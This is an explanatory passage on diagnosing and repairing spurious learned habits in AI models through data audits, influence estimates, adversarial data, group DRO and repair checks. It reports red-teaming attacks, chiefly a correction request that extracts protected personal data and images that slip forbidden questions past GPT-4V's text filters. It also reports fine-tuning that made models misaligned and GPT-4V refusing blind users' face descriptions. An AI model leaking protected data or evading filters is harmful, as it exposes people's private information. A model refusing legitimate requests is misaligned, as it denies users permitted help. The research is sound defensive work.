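TURF searched only the examples for supervised fine-tuning, but a fault may come from somewhere else, or later training may change it. Ai2 has published versions of Tülu 3 from after each of three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues measured several learned habits in each version, including very short answers to questions in Malay and Indonesian. Later training strengthened some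 habits and weakened others, but in general none disappeared, and the researchers found no way to predict which would get stronger.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with Apertus v1.5, an openly published Swiss model. The main test was about privacy. The system prompt contained the records of three invented people and a rule against sharing anyone else's data. A user then stated a wrong social security number or diagnosis for another person and asked the model to correct it. The 8-billion-parameter version revealed the protected information in 71% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 82% after reinforcement learning and 97% after DPO.

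The reinforcement learning used 349,300 prompts on subjects such as maths, code and following instructions, none of them about safety. DPO for this version favoured whichever reply a judge found most helpful. Correcting a wrong number is ordinarily helpful, so both stages may have rewarded a general habit of correcting errors without anyone noticing that it conflicted with confidentiality. Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining the model.

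In the 70-billion-parameter version, DPO did reduce disclosure in response to direct requests, from 32% to 4%. But the released version still disclosed the information in response to the request for a correction 95% of the time. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that DPO had solved the problem.

Stereotyping stayed roughly stable across the stages. Given a story that did not reveal who was to blame, the released 8-billion-parameter model blamed the stereotyped person in 28% of cases and the other person in 2%. The stability across stages suggests that the cause may lie in pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. Otroshi Shahreza did not test a version from before fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the two. The test also used variations on only 17 basic items, so it could have missed a modest change.

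Swapping the fine-tuning data between models can separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing the models' answers to a neutral prompt with their answers to one that contained a nudge. To test for anchoring, for example, they first asked whether the model would allocate more than 74% of a budget, then asked how much it would allocate.

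Models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared fine-tuning data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from fine-tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014.

Even 0.104 is a weak separation, so the fine-tuning data and chance clearly mattered too. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could explain some of the difference. But Itzhak and colleagues saw the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more similar.

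The findings are consistent with the Tülu 3 experiments because the two concern different kinds of fault. A stock phrase or a reaction to one question format can come entirely from fine-tuning examples. Broad tendencies in judgement, such as anchoring, seem to come more from pre-training, so searching only the fine-tuning data could miss their source.

### Estimating the effect of single examples

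A developer who knows which training stage caused a failure still has many examples to search. They can measure one example's effect exactly by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results, but doing this for every example in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data would take 940,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model.

Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. There is also a direction that would make the failure more likely. The simplest estimate multiplies the two, weight by weight, and adds up the results:

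influence ≈ *f*₁*u*₁ + *f*₂*u*₂ + …

Here *u* is the change to the model's weights from training on the example, and *f* is the direction of change that strengthens the failure. In a model with only two weights and *f* = (3, 1), an example with *u* = (2, 1) has an influence of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on it makes the failure more likely. An example with *u* = (−1, 2) has an influence of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so training on it makes the failure slightly less likely.

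The full formula also includes the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. The inverse corrects for how the same push moves the weights further in some directions than others. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions. At that rate, scoring Tülu 3's fine-tuning data would take almost 13 days. They also point out that influence functions tend to favour examples that share words with the test prompt, even when the developer is interested in a general trait such as flattery.

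An alternative to ordinary influence functions measures each training example's influence on a concept instead of on a single response. The concept is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, with bad medical advice or insecure code, for instance. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the unwanted trait on every dataset, and ranking by concept worked best. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly each example activates the concept, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

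Flawed examples are easier to pick out when they make up half the data, but the 250 invention questions made up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's training data. A developer also has to name the concept in advance, much as SURF requires a rubric.

Independent checks of influence methods have produced mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of data. High-influence examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple word matching performs better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened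 when researchers removed or reweighted the examples.

A high influence score is a reason to inspect an example, but retraining is still necessary to confirm the example's effect. TURF describes a pattern in words, so a developer can check for it with a keyword search. Influence functions may find examples that share no describable feature, but they require the model's weights as well as its training data.

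### Auditing a dataset before training

Developers can also look for likely shortcuts before they train a model. *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, an August 2026 news report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the example of skin images from two clinics, one of which specialised in cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the ruler and that clinic's camera with cancer, then fail on photographs from a phone.

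The tool in the report is G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it scores each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, in two ways. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known

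This is the same calculation as for the cow photographs and their backgrounds. G-AUDIT then adjusts the result for chance and scales it so that an attribute scores 1 if it fully determines the label.

Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the image. If no model can predict the year from the image, the year can't serve as a shortcut, however useful it would be. But a model might predict the clinic from signs of the cancer. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate predictor on the images with each label when the disease affects the image's appearance.

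They applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images that other researchers use to train cancer classifiers:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

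Image height has nothing to do with cancer, but it can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The original height remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions.

The utilities look small, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a shortcut of this strength could do. They trained classifiers on images with an artificial mark, varying how closely the mark matched the label, and tested each classifier on images where the mark indicated the wrong label. At utilities like those of height and year, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and always misleading in the test.

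Another audit covered 5,201 extracts from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three labelling tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so a developer who checked only demographic attributes would have missed the greater risk.

The approach has experimental support. For *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, researchers planted artefacts in medical images and trained hundreds of models on them. The screening reliably identified even nearly imperceptible artefacts.

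G-AUDIT can only score attributes that somebody has recorded. The skin collection's metadata did not list rulers, so the audit could at best flag them indirectly, through the year or image size. A high score also doesn't prove a flaw. Age, for instance, may be a legitimate clue to cancer, so an expert has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a problem. Skin colour's utility of zero means only that skin colour doesn't predict the label in this collection. A classifier could still do badly on dark skin if the training data had too few examples of it.

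Applying this to a chatbot's fine-tuning data is harder because the data has no single label to predict and no ready list of attributes. The phrases that TURF generates could serve as that list, and a developer could then search for pairs such as formal vocabulary and code before any user ran into the fault.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer can spot a shortcut in a trained model from explanations of its ordinary predictions. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). Adding the cue to an image made these classifiers switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

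The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: maps of the influential parts of an image, scores for how much the classifier relied on named concepts, and rankings of training images by influence. When the researchers knew about the cue and tested for it, the methods could usually detect the tag and the stripes, but most did poorly on the blur. When they examined only ordinary images without the cue, none of the methods conclusively revealed the problem. The maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for classifiers that did not rely on it.

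People who saw the explanations did no better. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had not been warned about possible cues gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations therefore made people warier but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been warned, only the concept scores lowered the median rating to 2.

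The study covers only image classifiers and methods from 2022 or earlier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods in the same situation and suggests that some may detect unknown cues after all.

This is difficult partly because an ordinary image lacks the cue that triggers the shortcut, so the explanation can't show the classifier using it. TURF avoids this problem by starting from a prompt that has already caused a failure and therefore probably contains the cue. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise starting influence rankings from an input that contains the suspected cue. A developer without such an input has to find one first, by red-teaming the model or waiting for users to report a failure.

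## Repairing a fault by changing the data or the training

A developer can help repair a fault by pairing each prompt that exposed it with a better response and adding the pairs to the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-4V's ungrounded judgements about people, which are conclusions that neither the picture nor the user's text supports.

### Teaching GPT-4V to refuse

Testers drew these judgements out of early versions of the model by making it choose between several options and explain its choice. The explanations often contained stereotypes. Open-ended requests also drew out such judgements. For example, when a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model talked about body weight and body positivity.

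After human review, OpenAI added the examples from the red-teaming campaign to the post-training data, with a refusal as the target response. One example paired a photograph with the question "What is this person's personality type?" After this training, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded judgements in internal tests. Teaching it to refuse briefly was harder, and the share of refusals in the short style OpenAI wanted rose from 7.5% to 50%.

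A model that refused every question would also get a perfect refusal rate, so a fair test would also include questions that the picture can answer, such as what the person is holding. Without them, the test can't rule out that the model has only learned to refuse whenever a photograph shows a person. This would be a new shortcut, similar to Tülu 3's refusal to discuss the iPhone 13.

Refusals also deny help to people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, a service that describes the world to blind and low-vision users, and the test group grew from about 200 people to 16,000. These users repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own, which is information a sighted person gets at a glance. OpenAI called its refusals a conservative approach and was working on a way for the service to describe faces without naming anyone.

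The training probably didn't remove the bias. It taught the model to reply differently to one kind of request, and a refusal contains no information about which conclusions a picture supports. Any link between appearance and character could still affect tasks that the model doesn't refuse, such as writing a story about the person in the photograph. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, almost never chose a stereotyped answer on BBQ but still wrote stereotyped characters for StereoTales.

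Refusing to judge someone's personality from a photograph still helps, because nobody can act on a judgement the model doesn't give. But it would be better to train the model to explain that the photograph doesn't show personality. Testers would also need to check other tasks before calling the bias repaired.

### Paying people to fool the model

In adversarial data collection, people or programs write inputs that fool a current model, and developers use these inputs as training or test examples. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to natural language inference, the task where crowd workers had earlier left many accidental cues.

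A worker received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence that fitted the label but might mislead the model. The worker saw the model's prediction at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people checked the sentences that the model had misclassified. The researchers then trained a new model with the added data and started another round. Three rounds produced 162,865 training examples.

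RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 31.1% on the new test sets after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Adding the adversarial examples and some fact-checking data to the training data raised its score to 53.7%, while its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI barely changed.

The gains were uneven on tests of specific weaknesses. Adding the adversarial examples to the model's training data raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Accuracy on negation, one of the best-known cues in the older data, barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%, and accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap fell from 67.9% to 67.4%. These results roughly follow what the workers chose to attack, since more than 30% of the examples in each of the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities.

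Nie and colleagues compared their data mainly with older datasets, which differ from it in many ways besides the use of a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions without a model. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

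Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests. One test used questions that people had written in earlier work to fool RoBERTa. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of them, compared with 12.8% for a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary questions.

The results on 12 other question-answering datasets were much worse. On nine of them, BERT scored higher after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled it, and on six the difference was more than ten percentage points. On biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on those that had fooled it.

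The workers' incentives explain at least part of this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked fewer of them. Only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT in the validation set began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. A model trained on the adversarial set therefore learned from an unrepresentative sample of the questions people ask.

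Two inexpensive changes to the training data helped. A random sample of everything the workers wrote while trying to fool the model usually made better training data than only the attempts that succeeded. Mixing adversarial questions with the original training data also narrowed the gap with ordinary questions, though training on ordinary questions often still gave better results.

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that more rounds would change the result, and ran 20. One group of workers wrote examples without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote about 1,000 test examples without trying to fool a model.

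Ordinary data gave the best accuracy over the first four rounds, but then its benefits levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Retraining seems to make the difference, because a trick that worked last week stops earning the bonus and workers have to look for another. The main limitation is that all the training and test examples concerned the same ten passages. The experiment shows that many rounds cover those passages better, but it doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new ones.

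A developer who runs one red-teaming campaign and trains on the successful attacks is in a similar situation to Kaushik and colleagues. The model will probably improve on the weaknesses that were attacked, but it may get worse in other areas unless the developer also trains it on plenty of ordinary data.

### Removing, balancing and pairing examples

Deleting bad examples works well when they are distinctive and the developer can find them, as with Tülu 3's stock phrase. Deletion also removed a fault that researchers had planted in Olmo 3, a later Ai2 model. After they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. An LLM judge then chose 6,000 examples to delete, 97% of which were risky financial advice. Retraining on the rest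 lowered the rate to zero, while deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered it only to 13.9%.

The same methods mostly failed on habits that nobody had planted, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 25,000 ordinary examples and scored each one for how much it seemed to contribute to a habit. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Many habits even appeared after training on coding examples alone. Refusing requests was the main exception.

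Their best guess is that the model had already learned these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. If so, the habits can't be removed by deleting a small set of examples. This fits the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that broad tendencies in judgement come more from pre-training than from fine-tuning. However, the filtering experiment used only 1% of the full fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added weights, so filtering at full scale might work better.

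Balancing changes the proportions of examples in the data without changing the examples themselves. A developer can add examples that break the link between cue and answer, as Murray and colleagues did with questions about real inventions, or discard examples that fit that link. Discarding examples wastes data. In the Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A subset with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background can therefore have at most 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training data.

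Counterfactual augmentation pairs each training example with an edited copy. If the developer knows which misleading cue the model relies on, the copy changes that cue and keeps the answer, for example by swapping "he" for "she" in a medical case where sex is irrelevant. If the cue is unknown, the copy can instead change the content that determines the answer. In the version that Kaushik and colleagues describe, crowd workers edit a document until the opposite label fits.

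Suppose 100 film reviews mention the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative, so the word predicts a bad review. Workers then copy each review and make the smallest edits that reverse its verdict. This adds 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, all of which still mention "horror". Of the resulting 200 reviews, 100 are positive and 100 are negative, so the word no longer predicts the verdict, even if nobody noticed that it once did.

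Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on examples edited to change their labels did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the edits can introduce new cues. If workers usually reverse a verdict by inserting "not", the word becomes a clue to the label, as it did in SNLI. The method also needs a person or program that can change the answer without changing much else, which is easy with a film review but hard with a chest X-ray.

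### Training for the worst group

Developers can also leave the data as it is and change the training objective. This requires dividing the data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and cue. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A model that relies on a shortcut can have high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy, because the groups where the shortcut fails are small.

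Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

choose the model that minimises max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ)

Here *L*₁ is the average loss on the training examples in the first group, and so on for all *m* groups. Take two groups, with 90% of the examples in the first and 10% in the second, and two candidate models:

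| Model | Loss on first group | Loss on second group | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The average for model A is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.21, so ordinary training selects it. Group DRO selects model B. It uses the maximum group loss because a developer may not know how common each group will be in use. Whatever the mix, the overall loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest one. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups that currently have high losses.

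*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures a model's reliance on a shortcut as the gap between its largest group loss and its average loss. The gap is 0.99 for model A and 0.09 for model B. The paper applies the idea to an AI agent that had learned to use web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for maths. The factual questions in its training data came with a pair of formatting tags. When the researchers added these tags to a maths question, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

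Group DRO can fail to help when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the minority, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce, even though the model still fails on new examples from the minority group. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise hair colour, and gender is the misleading cue. Ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

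The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training data so closely, for example by stopping early. Group DRO then reached 88.3% on CelebA's worst group, while ordinary training with early stopping fell to 25.0%. A network that cannot fit every example will get some wrong, and with ordinary training those are the rare cases. Group DRO's average accuracy dropped to 91.8%, however, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training without early stopping.

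### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier's final layer sets how much each feature extracted by earlier layers counts towards each label. If the network has learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, perhaps only the final layer's weights are wrong.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks on bird images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal images and 93.7% on the grey ones. They trained another network with no minority images, so every bird matched its background. It scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned what the birds looked like, but on the normal images the backgrounds overrode that information in their predictions.

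One repair is to train the network as usual, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. Training the new layer takes minutes because the rest of the network stays fixed. Researchers compared several methods by worst-group accuracy, the percentage of correct predictions in the group where the model does worst. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims can act as a misleading cue for toxicity.

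| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Balanced subset | Training and validation data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

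Training on the balanced subset does well on images even though it discards nearly all the data, but it gains only 3 points on MultiNLI. Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO with far fewer labels. Because it makes the model give up a cue that was usually right, it lowers average accuracy by 4 to 5 points on three of the four datasets, when the average weights each group by its share of the training data.

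Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancerous ones do. The researchers pasted patches onto some cancer images to test every combination of patch and diagnosis.

| Images | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
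|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The worst group gained 21 points, which is a success by the usual measure. But the classifier now wrongly flags 22% of benign lesions without a patch, up from about 6%. Accuracy rose in both cancer groups and fell in both benign ones, which suggests that much of the change comes from predicting cancer more often. This may be because the retraining set had equal numbers of benign and cancer images, while benign images heavily outnumbered cancer images in the original training data. A clinic might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, since a missed cancer is usually worse, but predicting cancer more often isn't the same as learning to ignore the patch.

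Le and colleagues also looked at what individual units in the network respond to. Some responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The last layer can give such a unit more or less weight but can't separate its two functions, and retraining kept some of these units. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from maps of influential image regions, which can mislead.

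### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO requires a group label on every training example, while last-layer retraining requires group labels only on a small set. For either method, someone must first identify the cue, which is often the hardest part.

*Just Train Twice* needs no group labels on the training data because it uses a first model's mistakes as a stand-in for the minority groups. The first model correctly classifies most examples that follow the shortcut, so its errors should include many examples that break the shortcut. A second model then trains with extra weight on those errors, though they will also include mislabelled and merely difficult examples. In practice, the method still uses a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field do the same, including those described as working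 without group information.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find cues that people had not thought of. A program picks out the units in an image network that matter most for a class. A person then looks at the images that activate each unit most strongly and decides whether the unit detects the object or something incidental. Flowers, for example, are the object for "daisy" but incidental for "monarch butterfly". Across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, the researchers found 630 incidental features in 357 classes.

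The program can then rank each class's images by how strongly the incidental features appear. Otters in water rank high, and otters on land rank low. Retraining the last layer on low-ranked images reduced the gap in accuracy between the two ends of the ranking, with little loss of overall accuracy. Across 89 models, the gap tended to be large in the same classes. This suggests that the data matters more than the training method, which is a reason to repair the data where possible.

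Several methods try to work without human labels. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) looks for signs of a cue outside the model under repair, and reports better worst-group accuracy in vision, language, speech and medical imaging. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to stop a model from coming to rely, during fine-tuning, on a hidden factor that happens to accompany the task. In its main example, fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code also made it misaligned on general questions. The method removed all the misaligned responses and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

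Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, repair a model after fine-tuning without retraining it. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components ordered by size, and discard the smallest. On CivilComments, this shrank the gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. It seems to work because the shortcut is mainly in the small components, but Sun and Troitskii call the evidence preliminary. When fine-tuning could teach the model only the shortcut, discarding components returned the model to where it started.

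### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

If the data will always contain some spurious correlations, a developer might want a training method that resists them. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-training methods, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs.

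The researchers planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and trained Llama models of three sizes. In some datasets, correct responses always contained an irrelevant feature, such as a date. In others, the correct responses covered too narrow a range, such as maths answers between 1 and 5. The table shows average accuracy across the three sizes, first with 10% of the data affected and then with 90%.

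| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, certain words in every correct solution | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths, answers only from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a document, date in every correct answer | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a document, answer only late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
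| Questions about a document, correct answer always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training does better on maths and supervised fine-tuning does better on questions about documents. The scores support this, but most of the gaps are already there when only 10% of the data has the pattern, so they reflect how well each method suits the task more than how well it resists shortcuts. The change in score as that share rises from 10% to 90% is the better measure of resistance, and it is small in most rows. The experiment didn't include a comparison with unaltered data, which would have helped.

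The clearest difference is in the last row, where supervised fine-tuning lost 36 points. It trains a model to reproduce the target response, so a model trained mostly on "no answer" learns to give it. The settings may also have contributed. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data, compared with one for KTO, and its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was four times KTO's and nearly seven times DPO's. With fewer passes or a lower learning rate, it might have picked up less of the pattern. I wouldn't choose a training method on this evidence, and none of the three replaces checking the data.

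### Repairs outside the training

Developers can also change the system around a model, which is quicker than retraining and easier to undo. System instructions are the simplest option, but they reduced, and did not eliminate, the failures that SURF found in Claude models and the stereotypes in StereoTales. Averaging a model's answers over several orderings of the options reduces position bias in the result, but doesn't change the model's tendency to favor certain positions.

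Filters check what goes into a model or comes out of it. OpenAI had text filters for GPT-4V, but users could get around them by putting a forbidden question into a picture, so OpenAI used software to extract the text from uploaded images and passed it to a moderation system. OpenAI's refusal system and the model's own training together refused 100% of screenshots of prompts that the model should refuse.

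A text reader doesn't help when a picture of a knife replaces the word in a request, so OpenAI used training for that case. GPT-4 picked the most harmful phrases in existing prompts, a program replaced them with images from the web, and people removed the poor substitutions. After training on these prompts, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

Be My Eyes handled ordinary errors without changing the model. It told users not to rely on the descriptions for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing a street, and let them switch to a human volunteer at any time. These measures are sensible for a model that sometimes invents menu items, but they only help users who suspect a mistake or know that the task is risky.

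Filters work poorly against many of the faults that red-teaming finds, because the individual outputs look harmless. No filter would stop GPT-4V from recommending the state whose flag came first, or block a story merely because its Jewish character is a banker. Filters and system prompts also leave the fault in the model's weights, so users can run into it again if a developer offers the model through an API without the system prompt or builds another product on it without the filter.

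## Checking that a repair holds

When developers check a repair by rerunning the prompts that exposed the fault, the model can appear to improve even if they have changed nothing. Suppose a model fails on each of a set of prompts 30% of the time, and testers record each prompt when they see it fail. If they try the recorded prompts again, the unchanged model will answer about 70% of them well. Developers should therefore rerun the old model alongside the new one, several times per prompt. They also need a test they can repeat later, because further training may bring the fault back.

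### Turning a finding into a permanent test

OpenAI built such tests for DALL-E 3, an image generator. A language model turns each user's request into a prompt for the generator. Testers had found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI followed up some of these findings. GPT-4 generated a larger set of prompts from the ones the testers had written. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to satisfy the rules.

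OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes tests made from red-teaming data as repeatable on future versions of a model. Running them is also much cheaper than bringing the testers back each time.

The DALL-E 3 classifier checked only text, so it would miss the problem if a harmless prompt led the image generator to draw every doctor as a man. People also need to check a sample of the classifier's verdicts on each new version.

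The same approach works for ordinary faults. GPT-4o's testers had many voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings to help build tests of how well the model performs across voices.

### What a sound check contains

Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected true statements such as 5+8=13. A developer might repair this by training the model on examples in which it agrees with true statements, but the model could learn to agree with everything. The check therefore has to include false statements that the model should still reject.

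The table gives invented error rates for the old model and three attempted repairs.

| Test items | Old model | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, all true statements | 90% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| True statements in new wordings | 40% | 38% | 1% | 4% |
| False statements in the same wordings | 5% | 5% | 92% | 6% |
| Unrelated tasks | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |

Only repair C mostly fixed the fault. Repair A taught the model little beyond the original prompts. After repair B, the model accepts nearly every false statement, even though it looks best on the original prompts.

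True and false statements should use the same wording, such as "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is 2+5=8?", so that the model can't infer the answer from the wording. Testers can then count a pair as correct only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. A model that always agrees gets half the statements right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. The false statements should also include cases the old behaviour was meant to handle, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane.

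The new items should vary things that the original prompts did not, such as the language or the kind of fact. There also have to be enough of them to detect rare failures. A model that fails on 3% of such items has about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so a perfect score on 100 items can't rule out a failure rate of almost 3%.

For faults that testers can trigger by editing an input, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an upper limit on the remaining errors. Leaving out the allowance for small samples, it is:

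error rate on edited inputs ≤ error rate on ordinary inputs + share of answers that change / (1 − share of bad edits)

If an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, a model can get the edited input wrong only if it got the original wrong or changed its answer. Some edits accidentally change the correct answer, and people estimate the share of these bad edits by inspecting a sample. If a model gets 2% of ordinary inputs wrong, changes its answer on 1% of edited ones, and 10% of the edits are bad, its error rate on the properly edited inputs is at most 2% + 1%/0.9 ≈ 3.1%.

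In Alavi's experiments with bird photographs, the limit was 7.8–8.9%, well above the measured error of 1.6–1.8%. It applies only to the kinds of edit tested, and it assumes that the filter for bad edits doesn't favour particular kinds of input. The developer must also calculate it on data that wasn't used to find the fault or choose the repair.

The check needs to include unrelated tasks because a repair can worsen a model's performance elsewhere. For example, retraining the last layer of the skin-cancer classifier caused more false alarms.

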